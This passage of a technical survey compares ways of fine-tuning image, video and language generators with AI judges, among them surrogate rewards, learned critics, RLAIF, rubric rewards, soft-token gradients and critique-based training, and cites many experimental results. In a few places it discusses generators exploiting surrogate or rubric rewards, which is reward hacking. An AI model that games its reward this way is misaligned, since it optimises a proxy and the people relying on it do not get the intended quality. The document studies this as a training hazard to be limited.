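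An untrained projector produces noise far from the surrogate's training data, and Tong and colleagues report that the surrogate then gives no useful signal. They first train the projector to stay near ordinary random noise, then keep penalizing it for moving away. With this penalty, the average prompt-matching score on new seeds was 70.55 out of 99, compared with 69.49 for SDXL without the projector. With half the penalty, it was 69.31. Each average covers about 750 pictures and has a standard error of around 1.1, so neither difference from SDXL is conclusive. The pictures also became less varied.

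A penalty keeps the generator where a fixed surrogate is accurate, which limits how much the generator can improve. The other remedy is to keep refitting the surrogate on fresh outputs, as LaSRO and TDM-R1 do. This works in the one-number example, where a line refitted at a mean of 3 has a slope of $-0.238$, so the generator moves back.

Both papers compared refitting the surrogate with freezing it. Jia and colleagues got worse results when they froze it after pretraining. In *TDM-R1*, the reward rose more slowly and stopped at a lower level with a frozen surrogate, but that surrogate had also learned from a different generator's pictures, which the paper gives as one reason for the gap. These results support refitting, but neither paper measures how quickly a surrogate goes out of date or how often it needs new verdicts.

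Refitting can correct a mistake only after the generator has begun to produce pictures that reveal it. A surrogate may rank a batch correctly and still have the wrong gradient for a pixel pattern that never varies within the batch. The generator then moves toward that pattern, the judge scores the new pictures, and the surrogate learns from those scores. If the judge also overrates the pattern, refitting reinforces the mistake.

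Refitting also requires verdicts throughout training, whereas the noise projector's surrogate needed them only once. TDM-R1 needs one for every picture it generates, as a policy gradient does, so with a paid judge a surrogate like this saves money only if training takes fewer pictures. The verdicts used for refitting also serve as a check, since the generator is exploiting the surrogate if the surrogate's scores rise and the judge's don't.

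### Critics that predict the reward from a noisy picture

A learned critic is much like TDM-R1's surrogate. It takes an unfinished picture and predicts the finished version's reward, but training uses the critic's value instead of its gradient.

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) build a critic from a copy of the generator, with a small head that outputs one number, $V_\phi(x_t,t,c)$. They train the critic to minimise the squared difference between this number and the final reward. The advantage of a denoising step then depends on how the outcome compares with the critic's prediction, so training needs only one picture per prompt instead of a group.

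A critic's mistakes are less harmful than a surrogate's. When the critic is only a baseline subtracted from the judge's actual reward, a bad prediction makes the policy gradient noisier but leaves it correct on average. A surrogate's mistake changes the direction of the update. Many implementations also replace part of the final reward with the critic's predictions, which reduces noise further but lets some of the critic's errors bias the update.

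Liang and colleagues raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.16 to 0.64, while a group-based policy gradient using the same number of images per update reached 0.59. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the gap was smaller, 0.976 against 0.962. Without a 15-round warm-up that trained only the critic before the generator was updated, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached only 0.54. Warm-ups of 50 and 100 rounds did worse than 15 but better than none.

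Critics, like surrogates, worked better when they took latents as input. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, the latent critic led to a final reward of 0.391, compared with 0.332 to 0.361 for critics built on CLIP, BLIP and HPSv2.1 itself. Those critics need the unfinished picture decoded into pixels, and they took about three times as long to compute their predictions. Pictures decoded early in the process are blurry and unlike the images those models were trained on, whereas diffusion models are trained on noisy latents.

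The critic is differentiable, so it can also act as a surrogate after training. Liang and colleagues add its gradient to the generator's prediction at each denoising step to steer the image toward a higher expected reward without changing any weights. With the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, one steered image scored higher on HPSv2.1 than the best of several unsteered ones. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one steered image scored higher than a single unsteered image but lower than the best of several. For both generators, steering several images and keeping the best worked better than either method alone.

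## Language models and other generators that output tokens

The gradient methods in the last two sections rely on outputs that can change by a small amount, as a pixel's color can. Text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't change this way. A language model has to pick each token, which blocks the gradient just as it does in a judge that prints its score. So even if the judge returns a continuous number and the trainer has all the judge's weights, the reward gradient stops at the generator's choice of tokens. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that attention links the positions in a text by differentiable paths, and that only token sampling breaks them.

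Policy gradients get around the break in the gradient with little extra work, because a language model, unlike a flow model's standard sampler, already makes random choices with exact probabilities. They therefore became the default for language models, even when the reward model is differentiable. The update uses the derivative of the chosen token's log-probability, which is $1-p$ for that token's logit and $-p$ for every other token's logit, where $p$ is the probability of the token the logit belongs to. If a generator gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 and "risky" 0.4, and picks "safe", an update with an advantage of 1 raises the logit of "safe" by 0.4 times the learning rate and lowers that of "risky" by the same amount.

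### Preference labels from an LLM

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and a policy gradient trains the language model on the reward model's scores. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced some of the people in 2022. A model revised its own answers to follow a written list of principles, and an LLM supplied part of the preference labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, credit it as the first work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), but it didn't compare AI labels with human ones directly. They ran that comparison, and made their labels as follows:

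1. Show an LLM the context and two responses, and ask which is better.
2. Read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" instead of letting the LLM print one.
3. Swap the order of the responses, ask again and average, because LLM judges can favour a position.
4. Train a reward model to reproduce the averaged probabilities.

If the LLM prefers the first response with probability 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the soft label is the average, 0.6. The reward model fits this label best when it scores that response 0.41 higher than the other, since the sigmoid of 0.41 is about 0.6. A hard label of 1 would keep pushing the two scores apart, however close the comparison was.

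This reward model is a surrogate as defined in the previous section, but Lee, Phatale and colleagues still trained with REINFORCE because the generator outputs tokens. Like other surrogates, the reward model became less accurate as the generator changed, so they also tried direct RLAIF, which removes it. The LLM instead rates each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the expected score, rescaled to between −1 and 1.

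Human raters compared the results with each other and with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning:

| Comparison | Preferred the first, summaries | Preferred the first, helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against supervised only | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against supervised only | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Direct RLAIF against supervised only | 74% | 66% |

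On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, raters judged 88% of responses harmless when the model was trained with AI labels, 76% with human labels and 64% with supervised training only. Direct RLAIF achieved its results with a much smaller judge than the one that supplied the AI labels in the first three rows. When the judges were the same size, raters preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from the surrogate 60% of the time. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

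LLM labels can differ from human labels even when training on either gives equally good results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the LLM's preferences as a proxy for human preferences, one whose bias can carry over into the trained model.

### From one score to a rubric

More recent work often uses a generative reward model, a judge that writes its verdict as text or writes text before giving it. *Unified Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) trained small VLMs to answer questions about images. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter LLM, reads the question, a reference answer and the VLM's answer, then writes a brief explanation and returns 1 or 0. Unlike a simple parser, it can match "twenty percent" to a reference of "20".

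With this reward and GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on all 14 benchmarks, but only by about one point on average, or 1.8 with a newer variant of GRPO. The smallest, one-billion-parameter model got worse on five of the benchmarks. The gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B grew to 5.8 points when Lee, Hachiuma and colleagues also rewarded answers that resembled those of a 72-billion-parameter teacher. They also added the teacher's answers to the training groups, so a group could contain a correct answer even when the model being trained failed every time.

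Many questions have no single reference answer. Good medical advice, for instance, has to do several things at once, and one overall score hides which of them it did. A rubric splits the judgment into criteria written for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had LLMs write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from expert-style reference answers, with labels such as "essential", "optional" and "pitfall". Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, turn criteria like these into a reward in four steps:

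1. The generator answers the prompt.
2. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and outputs "True" or "False". It does this separately for each criterion.
3. Code adds up the weights of the criteria that came out "True". Faults have negative weights.
4. Code divides the sum by the total of the positive weights.

For example, an answer to a question about chest pain might earn 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for plain language, and lose 4 for naming a drug dose without knowing the patient's history. An answer that advises urgent care in plain language but also names a dose would score $(5+2-4)/10=0.3$, where 10 is the sum of the positive points.

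Other rules give the same answer a different reward. In the formula from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), avoiding a fault earns points and the divisor includes the fault's weight, so the answer gets $7/14=0.5$. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels all credit. The V-Rubrics judge is given only the answer and the criterion, not the image, so it can miss a visual mistake that the rubric's writer didn't foresee. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code instead of the judge to check dates, lists, coordinates and similar items. Under all of these rules, the reward is still a proxy that training can exploit.

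Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested their reward on medical and academic questions with three generators of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The judge was a frozen copy of the generator made before training, and a stronger model with a different prompt graded the final answers. They compared ordinary GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage, with a version that divides the reward among tokens. For each criterion met, this version computes the gradient of the judge's log-probability of "True" with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the judge. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding to estimate how much the token contributed, then uses a softmax to turn these estimates into shares of the reward.

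Llama 3.1 8B trained with ordinary GRPO scored 65.9 on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions. It scored 67.0 with RuscaRL, which also shows the generator parts of the rubric during training, and 68.9 when the reward was divided among tokens. With the smallest generator, dividing the reward among tokens beat RuscaRL by 1.1 points on ResearchQA and by 3.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. These gains are modest, but the judge was no better than the generator it trained.

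*Autorubric* (2026) trained a generator on 80% of 402 prompts, using a closed Gemini model to judge outputs against an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria per prompt. Fifty training steps cost about $12 in judge fees. Criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, while the generator still failed some criteria for content and facts. The reported checkpoint was selected as the best of ten on the same 81 validation prompts used to score it, so its score is probably somewhat too high. Scores from a second judge also improved, but *Autorubric* calls that check inconclusive.

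### Image generators that write first

Some image generators also output tokens. A tokenizer converts images into sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, the generator predicts such a sequence one token at a time, and a decoder turns it into pixels. As in a language model, the log-probability of the sequence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the trainer can use the same policy gradient.

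In *ReasonGen-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reinforced text and image together. They started from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that can output both, and fine-tuned it on 200,000 pictures with descriptions by GPT-4.1 models, so that it would write a plan before drawing. They then trained it with GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of plans and draws a picture after each, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether each picture matches the prompt. The judge doesn't score the plan, but every text and image token in a sequence gets the same advantage. The trainer drops groups in which all the verdicts agree.

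| Version | GenEval | Single-object prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| After fine-tuning on written plans | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Then GRPO with the 7B judge | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Then GRPO with a 3B judge instead | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| GRPO with the 7B judge, no fine-tuning on plans | 0.68 | 0.99 |

GRPO with the smaller judge made the generator worse, and the generator then failed even half the prompts that asked for a single object. In the *RewardDance* and *Diffusion-DRF* experiments, small judges mostly just gave smaller gains. The judge's mistakes seem to have caused the decline here, although this is one comparison and Zhang, Li and colleagues don't report how often each judge was right.

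Training with the seven-billion-parameter judge raised the score by 0.29, but most of that reversed a drop caused by fine-tuning on plans, and the net gain over Janus-Pro was 0.06. On another benchmark, the score for matching colours to objects rose from 0.64 to 0.83, and the score for spatial relations rose from 0.21 to 0.30. Every trained version in the table writes a plan first, so the comparison doesn't show how much writing a plan helps. The plans do affect the pictures. When Zhang, Li and colleagues changed "warm sunlight glows softly" to "bright sunlight shines" in one plan, the lighting in the picture changed to match.

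Entropy, which measures how spread out the token probabilities are, grew uncontrollably after about 100 training steps. A fixed entropy penalty reduced it too much, and the images lost variety. A penalty that adjusted automatically to keep entropy near a target kept training stable. Without it, the GenEval score was only 0.72.

*Selftok* argues that policy gradients work poorly with ordinary image tokens because each token describes a patch of the picture, and patches depend on each other in both directions. Improving the choice of a late token can therefore undo an earlier choice that training had already settled. Selftok's tokens correspond to successive denoising steps instead. This difference may explain part of Selftok's larger gains, but this kind of training also improved ReasonGen-R1, which uses patch tokens.

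### Blending tokens to restore the gradient

Instead of choosing a token, the generator can pass on a weighted average. If $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ and $E_j$ its embedding, the **soft embedding** is

$$\tilde e=\sum_j p_j\,E_j.$$

This average changes smoothly with the generator's weights, so a differentiable reward can send its gradient back through it. A related method, **Gumbel-softmax**, keeps the randomness of sampling. It adds random noise $g_i$ from a Gumbel distribution to each logit $z_i$ and computes

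$$\tilde y_i=\frac{e^{(z_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j+g_j)/\tau}}.$$

Picking the token with the largest $z_i+g_i$ samples exactly from the generator's probabilities. The formula replaces that pick with weights over the tokens, and nearly all the weight falls on one token when the temperature $\tau$ is low.

The reward model now scores a blend of tokens that no user will ever see. A vector that is half "cat" and half "dog" isn't a word, and a reward model trained on real text may score it strangely. In a language model, the blend also becomes the input for the next prediction, so the error can build up along the sentence. The **straight-through** version uses a real token in the forward pass and the blend only in the backward pass. The reward is then accurate, but its gradient is computed as if the generator had output a blend.

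Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, applied soft embeddings to image generators that predict all their tokens in one step. These generators usually put most of the probability on a few candidates per position, so the blend stays close to a real token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues prove that the reward of the blend differs from the average reward of real tokens by at most

$$\tfrac12 L\,\|\Sigma\|,$$

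where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the embeddings under the generator's probabilities and $L$ limits how sharply the reward curves.

That bound applies to the reward's value, but training uses its gradient. Suppose there are two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and the reward is the square of the embedding. If the second token has probability $p$, the true expected reward is $p$ and the reward of the blended embedding is $p^2$. At $p=0.1$ the values differ by only 0.09, but the derivative with respect to $p$ is 1 for the true expected reward and 0.2 for the blend. The blend's gradient is therefore five times too small when the better token is still unlikely.

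The approximation worked in practice. Zhu, Wang and colleagues used it to fine-tune two one-step generators on the gradients of CLIP and ImageReward, passed back through the tokenizer's decoder. The GenEval score of the generator distilled from MaskGen rose from 0.42 to 0.51, above the 0.48 of its 16-step teacher. The score of the one distilled from Meissonic rose from 0.43 to 0.53, above the 0.46 of its 32-step teacher. Training on the reward alone oversaturated the MaskGen generator's images, so they also kept the distillation loss for that generator.

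In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) tested the idea by training a language model, Qwen3-4B, to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. The reward model was a classifier built on the same model, with the same vocabulary, that scored up to 64 generated tokens. All methods trained for 250 steps. PPO is an older policy gradient method that clips its updates and trains a second network to predict the reward.

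| Method | Reward on test reviews | Standard deviation of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax blends | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| PPO | 0.510 | – |

The straight-through version earned clearly more reward but moved much further from the original model. Its KL divergence reached 10 to 12, while REINFORCE's stayed near zero, and a policy gradient run that moved further might have earned more reward too. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the test score, and no human checked whether the reviews still read well. The task is also about the easiest case for this method, because it is short and only tone matters.

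Nel's result seems to contradict that of Zhu, Wang and colleagues, who got better pictures with soft embeddings than with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, though they used an adversarial loss instead of a reward. The most important difference between the generators is that a one-step image generator never takes its own blends as input. Nel's blends were also unusually mixed. Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped at step 250, when it was still 1.82.

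Several other methods are meant to narrow the mismatch. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), which steers text during generation without changing any weights, feeds the reward model an adaptive mix of the real and blended embeddings. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses a policy gradient to train a model that reasons in blended tokens during both training and use. For speech, *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) trains a model that outputs audio tokens, using Gumbel-softmax and a reward network that reads those tokens directly. The reward is the log-probability this network assigns to the intended text. According to a follow-up, *RRPO* (2025), such a direct gradient also amplifies the reward model's flaws.

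All of this requires a judge that accepts the generator's blended tokens as input. Nel needed a reward model with the same vocabulary as the generator, which rules out closed judges and most open judges from other model families.

### Keeping the policy gradient and borrowing the judge's

A trainer can also use the judge's gradient only to decide which tokens deserve the credit. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, do this with a method called DATC, from October 2026. The reward model scores the real text, and one backward pass with the straight-through rule estimates how the reward would respond to each token's logits. For the token at position $t$, let $d_t$ be the estimated effect on the reward of making that token more likely. In a response of $T$ tokens, DATC multiplies the shared advantage $A$ by

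$$w_t=T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{A d_s/\tau}},$$

and limits each weight to at most 4 in the main experiments.

Suppose a response has four tokens, $\tau$ is 1, and $d_t$ is 1.1 for the last token and 0 for the others. If the response scored well, with $A=1$, the last token gets a weight of 2 and the others get 0.67 each. If it scored badly, with $A=-1$, the last token gets 0.4 and the others get 1.2 each, so training penalizes the token that the reward model favored less than it penalizes the others. The weights always average 1 and are never negative, so a wrong gradient can emphasize the wrong tokens but can't reverse the sign of any token's advantage.

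Hu, Zhu and colleagues compared DATC with GRPO on general instructions. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers on AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark.

| Generator | GRPO | DATC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base model | 37.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6% | 27.1% |

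The gain for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 is smaller than the variation between DATC's three runs, but the other three gains are well above it. On the Qwen3 base model, shuffling the token weights within each response lowered the win rate to 32.6%, below plain GRPO, so the gradient carries information about which tokens to credit. The extra backward pass increased total GPU time by 5.7% to 9.1%. The method still needs the reward model's weights and a matching tokenizer.

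### Training on the critique itself

Every method so far reduces the verdict to a number, even when the judge wrote a paragraph. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a score from 1 to 10 at most 3.3 bits. If the generator succeeds one time in a hundred, a yes-or-no verdict carries only 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always the same. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) argues that written feedback lies between a score and a full demonstration. Such feedback can locate an error, name the broken requirement or suggest a fix, and it takes less work than writing the right answer.

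The judge writes a critique of the language model's answer, the model revises the answer with the critique in its prompt, and the trainer fine-tunes the model to produce the revision from the original prompt alone. The revision is ordinary training text, so the method needs neither a reward gradient nor a policy gradient. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early studies trained on revisions without the critique, while later ones keep the critique in the training context.

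*Critique-GRPO* (2025) tested critiques on questions that models still failed in all four attempts after reinforcement learning. The models revised their answers after receiving one of three kinds of feedback: a bare statement of whether the answer was right, that statement plus the correct final answer, or a step-by-step evaluation. All three led to some correct revisions. The bare statement contains no more information than a reward of 0 or 1, so part of the benefit must come from another attempt with the verdict available, not from the detail in the critique.

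Other methods keep more of the feedback text. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to produce responses given the feedback they received, much as an image generator learns to produce pictures from captions. Prompting the model with favourable feedback should then produce a good response. One method in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* lets the trained model critique and revise its own responses without a judge. *Text2Grad* uses numerical rewards, but it links each critique to the words it concerns and gives those words their own reward.

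A generator that learns to follow critiques may also follow wrong ones, according to the survey. A mistaken numerical reward only makes an existing answer more or less likely, but a mistaken critique can put a new error into the revision, which the generator then learns to reproduce. The trainer can limit this by having the judge score each revision and keeping only those that score higher than the original. Most image generators take a prompt and cannot take a critique of their last picture as input, so the critique would have to be applied through a rewritten prompt or an editing model.

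## Is the reward gradient worth having?

Clark and colleagues argue that treating a differentiable reward as a black box wastes information. McAllister and colleagues found that a good black-box method loses very little. When they gave their method the true reward gradient, its results got slightly worse. If the gradient helps a lot, an open judge with token probabilities may be a better choice than a more accurate closed one. If it helps only a little, developers can use the most accurate judge they can afford.

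### Noise against bias

A reward value is one number per picture, while a reward gradient has one number for every value in the picture. To see how much this could matter, suppose a picture has $d$ values, the sampler adds standard normal noise $\epsilon$ to the generator's mean, and the reward is linear, $r(x)=g^\top x$, so that its gradient is $g$ everywhere. The pathwise estimator gets $g$ exactly from a single picture. The score-function estimator, with the expected reward as its baseline, gets $(g^\top\epsilon)\,\epsilon$. This is correct on average, but its expected squared error is

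$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(g^\top\epsilon)\,\epsilon-g\|^2=(d+1)\,\|g\|^2.$$

Averaging over $N$ pictures divides the mean squared error by $N$. For a compressed picture with 65,536 values, it takes about 65,500 pictures to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient. With 864 pictures, the number in one of McAllister and colleagues' training rounds, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

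The example overstates the problem, since policy gradients do train large generators. Training changes weights that all pictures and denoising steps share, so much of the noise probably cancels. The update also only has to increase the reward on average. McAllister and colleagues' finite-difference method should be less affected by noise, because two finished pictures usually differ in a recognisable way, such as an object having moved, rather than by random speckle.

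Lee and colleagues give a formula that explains why the policy gradient is noisiest near the end of sampling. If the trainer continues sampling $K$ times from the same noisy picture and averages the results, the variance of the policy-gradient estimate at that step is roughly

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(\frac{\sigma_t}{\beta\,\Omega_t}\Big)^2,$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the noise that the sampler adds, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $\Omega_t$ is how strongly the step responds to a change in the generator's score function. In a standard diffusion sampler $\Omega_t$ is close to $\sigma_t^2$, so the variance is about $1/(K\beta^2\sigma_t^2)$. Halving the added noise quadruples it, and the last steps add the least.

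Reward gradients have much less of this noise, but they can be wrong. The step-shaped reward in the background section had a pathwise gradient of zero everywhere, and Suh and colleagues showed that a steep but smooth reward can mislead in nearly the same way. This can happen in practice when the judge is confident. If its logit for "Yes" is 5 below its logit for "No", a picture scores 0.7 out of 100. The gradient predicts that an edit which raises the difference by 3 will add 2.0 points. The edit actually adds 11.3, because the score curve gets steeper along the way, and a method that compares the scores of the two pictures would measure that full increase.

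Backpropagating through a long chain of denoising steps to the generator's weights can also make gradients explode. Clark and colleagues found that clipping the gradient helped somewhat, but full backpropagation still performed worse than backpropagation through only a few steps. Scoring a quick estimate of the finished image avoids the long chain but introduces bias.

Lee and colleagues measured this trade-off on a two-dimensional problem where they could calculate the ideal correction exactly. At equal compute, the one-step guess gave a badly biased gradient early in sampling, while a policy gradient with complete rollouts was unbiased but needed many more samples. When gradient-based and value-only methods used the same lookahead, the gradient-based estimates usually improved faster as samples were added. With few samples, stopping a rollout early and scoring a guess could give a more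 accurate estimate than finishing it, despite the added bias, because the guess averages over many possible endings. This was especially true for value-only methods.

In theory, then, gradients work better when the reward is smooth and the path to the weights is short, and reward values work better when the reward is steep or the path is long. We can't tell from the theory which case applies to a VLM judge. Suh and colleagues proposed mixing the two estimates, and Lee and colleagues suggest the same for image generators but have not tried it.

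### What the experiments compared

The table lists the main comparisons. The numbers use different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Generator | Reward | Using the gradient | Using only values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Aesthetic score, 45 prompts | DRaFT, more than 200 times faster | DDPO, 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore plus a VLM's probability of "Yes" | 83.73 from the finished picture, 68.78 through the denoising steps | 84.25 with finite differences, 79.56 with Flow-GRPO, at the same number of pictures per round |
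| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | VLM answers about each video (Flow-GRPO's reward not stated) | Diffusion-DRF, 55.38 in 158 GPU-hours | Flow-GRPO, 50.64 in 167 GPU-hours |
| Flux | A VLM's desired answer, one prompt at a time | Dual-process training, minutes per prompt | Earlier reinforcement learning, hours, on broader tasks |

### The early case for gradients

Much of the belief that gradients are more efficient comes from Clark and colleagues' comparison of DRaFT with DDPO. Both methods trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise an aesthetic score on a 1-to-10 scale, using only the names of common animals as prompts. DDPO needed 50,000 reward queries to reach 7.4. That figure comes from a rerun by DDPO's developers, because the code behind their published result had a bug. DRaFT's variants learned far faster. In 2026, Ding still cited the comparison as the evidence that DDPO is less sample-efficient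 because it lacks gradient information.

The result is convincing for that reward, but the test favored gradient methods because the aesthetic score is smooth and training can raise it by changing style without getting any particular object right. Lee and colleagues think such tests failed to reveal the weaknesses of several later gradient methods, which score a one-step guess at the finished picture. When they trained on HPSv2.1 with GenEval's prompts, which require the right objects as well as an attractive picture, the original versions of those methods did much worse. Lee and colleagues fixed most of this by taking the gradient at the finished picture and giving the early, noisy steps more weight.

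DDPO is also no longer the strongest baseline. DanceGRPO clearly outperformed it on the same older generator, and McAllister and colleagues' method in turn beat Flow-GRPO, a close relative of DanceGRPO. Even these newer policy-gradient methods have avoidable weaknesses, which *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) again traces to their noisy rollouts and training targets. A method that uses the reward gradient may beat one of them because of those weaknesses, which another value-only method might not have.

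### The same judge with and without its gradient

Among 2026 experiments, part of McAllister and colleagues' ablation comes closest to isolating the effect of the gradient. Their reward adds PickScore to a tenth of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's "Yes" score. Both parts are differentiable, so they could keep the judge, generator, prompts and number of pictures fixed and change only the direction of each update to the generator. One variant replaces the finite difference with the true reward gradient at the finished picture and applies it to every denoising step. Another also backpropagates that gradient through the sampler to give each step its own direction.

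On OneIG-Bench, the unmodified method scored 82.13 after 200 rounds and 84.25 at its best. The corresponding scores were 81.47 and 83.73 with the true gradient at the finished picture, and 66.69 and 68.78 with backpropagation through the sampler.

Backpropagating through the sampler caused the large drop. Training with a gradient from the same judge scored 4.2 points above Flow-GRPO's best when the gradient skipped the denoising steps, but 10.8 points below it when the gradient went through them. Whether a gradient method works seems to depend more on how the gradient reaches the weights than on whether the judge provides one. This result is not evidence against DRaFT or *Diffusion-DRF*, which backpropagate through only the last few steps.

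The difference of 0.52 points between finite differences and the true gradient is too small to show which is better, because the ablation reports one score per version and no spread between runs. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 15 runs of each version. The result does show that the true gradient brought no large improvement in this setup, even though it gives the exact direction in which the reward rises fastest for a given picture.

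McAllister and colleagues suggest one reason is that raw reward gradients can point toward reward hacking. Their own estimate averages the reward over nearby pictures and uses only differences that the sampler produced, so it is unlikely to find a pixel pattern that raises the judge's score but never appears in the generator's pictures. The true gradient has no such restriction. Jia and colleagues' result with LaSRO is consistent with this, since a surrogate that had learned to imitate ImageReward trained generators better than ImageReward's own gradient did.

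The judge's confidence may also have made the true gradient less effective. McAllister and colleagues used the probability of "Yes" as the reward, and its gradient is almost zero for pictures that fail badly. Using the log-odds would have avoided this but also changed the reward.

The setup also left little room for the gradient's main advantage, low noise, to affect the results. Each round generated 864 pictures for four weight updates, and with 216 pictures per update, a value-only method can average away much of its noise. McAllister and colleagues retuned the amount of sampling randomness for each version but used the same learning rate throughout. The gradient's less noisy update direction might have allowed larger steps or smaller batches.

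Results from separate papers suggest that using the reward gradient could greatly reduce the number of pictures needed for training. Passaro and colleagues trained the same generator on PickScore with SERF, which also applies the gradient from the finished picture at many noise levels. They reached a PickScore of 23.45 with at most 300 updates of 64 pictures each, or no more than 19,200 pictures. In McAllister and colleagues' runs, Flow-GRPO took 1,000 rounds, or 864,000 pictures, to reach 23.43, and their own method reached 23.76 with 400,000. But the comparison favors SERF, because Passaro and colleagues used classifier-free guidance, which by itself raised the original generator from 19.84 to 21.54 on their prompts, while McAllister and colleagues switched it off. The test prompts also differed. Passaro and colleagues compared SERF only with other gradient methods, so their paper doesn't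 provide a fairer figure.

However, McAllister and colleagues' method reached a higher PickScore than ReFL, which uses PickScore's gradient at a one-step guess. They call the comparison approximate because they had to estimate how many pictures ReFL had used. Given both results, SERF's advantage may come as much from scoring finished pictures as from having a gradient.

In *FewStepRL*, Lin and colleagues compared gradient methods with group-based ones on few-step generators. In their image experiments the whole reward is differentiable, so both kinds of method can train on it. The gradient methods took the least time per round, at 219 seconds for ReFL and 268 for FewStepOPSD, because they compute one update direction per picture and query the network once for it instead of four times. However, two quality scores outside the reward peaked by round 100 for both methods and then fell, while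 the reward kept rising. Lin and colleagues selected ReFL's checkpoint at round 200, after 12.2 hours, and FewStepOPSD's at round 400, after 29.8 hours. Raising the reward quickly saves less time than it seems to if the reward stops tracking quality that early. In the video experiments only part of the reward is differentiable, so the gradient methods could use less of it.

Language models provide cleaner tests, although on a different kind of output. Hu and colleagues weighted tokens by the reward model's gradient, and their gains are good evidence that the gradient contains useful information beyond the reward value. The gains don't show that training should follow the reward gradient directly, because a policy gradient still determined the direction of each update. Nel followed the reward gradient directly and beat REINFORCE on reward, but with much more drift from the original model.

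### Comparisons that also change the judge

*Diffusion-DRF* reports a much larger advantage for gradients. It compares methods by fine-tuning the same video generator on the same data, and reports the best checkpoint for each. Its own method scored 55.38 on VBench-2.0, and Flow-GRPO scored 50.64. Total training time was similar, about 5% less for Diffusion-DRF. Each Flow-GRPO step took 75 seconds because it generates a group of videos for each prompt. Each Diffusion-DRF step took 23.7 seconds, but Diffusion-DRF trained for three times as many steps.

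Yet the original generator scored 52.99, so Flow-GRPO had made it worse. Its physics score rose from 48.40 to 54.37, while creativity fell from 53.79 to 44.71. Policy gradients can do better on video, since human artists preferred the videos from DanceGRPO's fine-tuned generator. *Diffusion-DRF* doesn't state which reward Flow-GRPO was trained on, so the failure could come from the reward, the settings or the lack of a gradient.

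Other results in the same paper show how much the judge matters. These three methods all backpropagated through their judge:

| Judge | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 49.62 |
| VideoAlign | 53.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with detailed reference answers (Diffusion-DRF) | 55.38 |

Changing the judge and its questions moved the score by 5.8 points, more than the 4.7 points between Diffusion-DRF and Flow-GRPO. Training on PickScore's gradient gave a worse generator than Flow-GRPO did. Training on VideoAlign's gradient gave a small improvement for 50 GPU-hours. Diffusion-DRF scored 1.8 points higher but used about three times as many GPU-hours. The baselines are single runs, and the human raters compared Diffusion-DRF only with the original generator.

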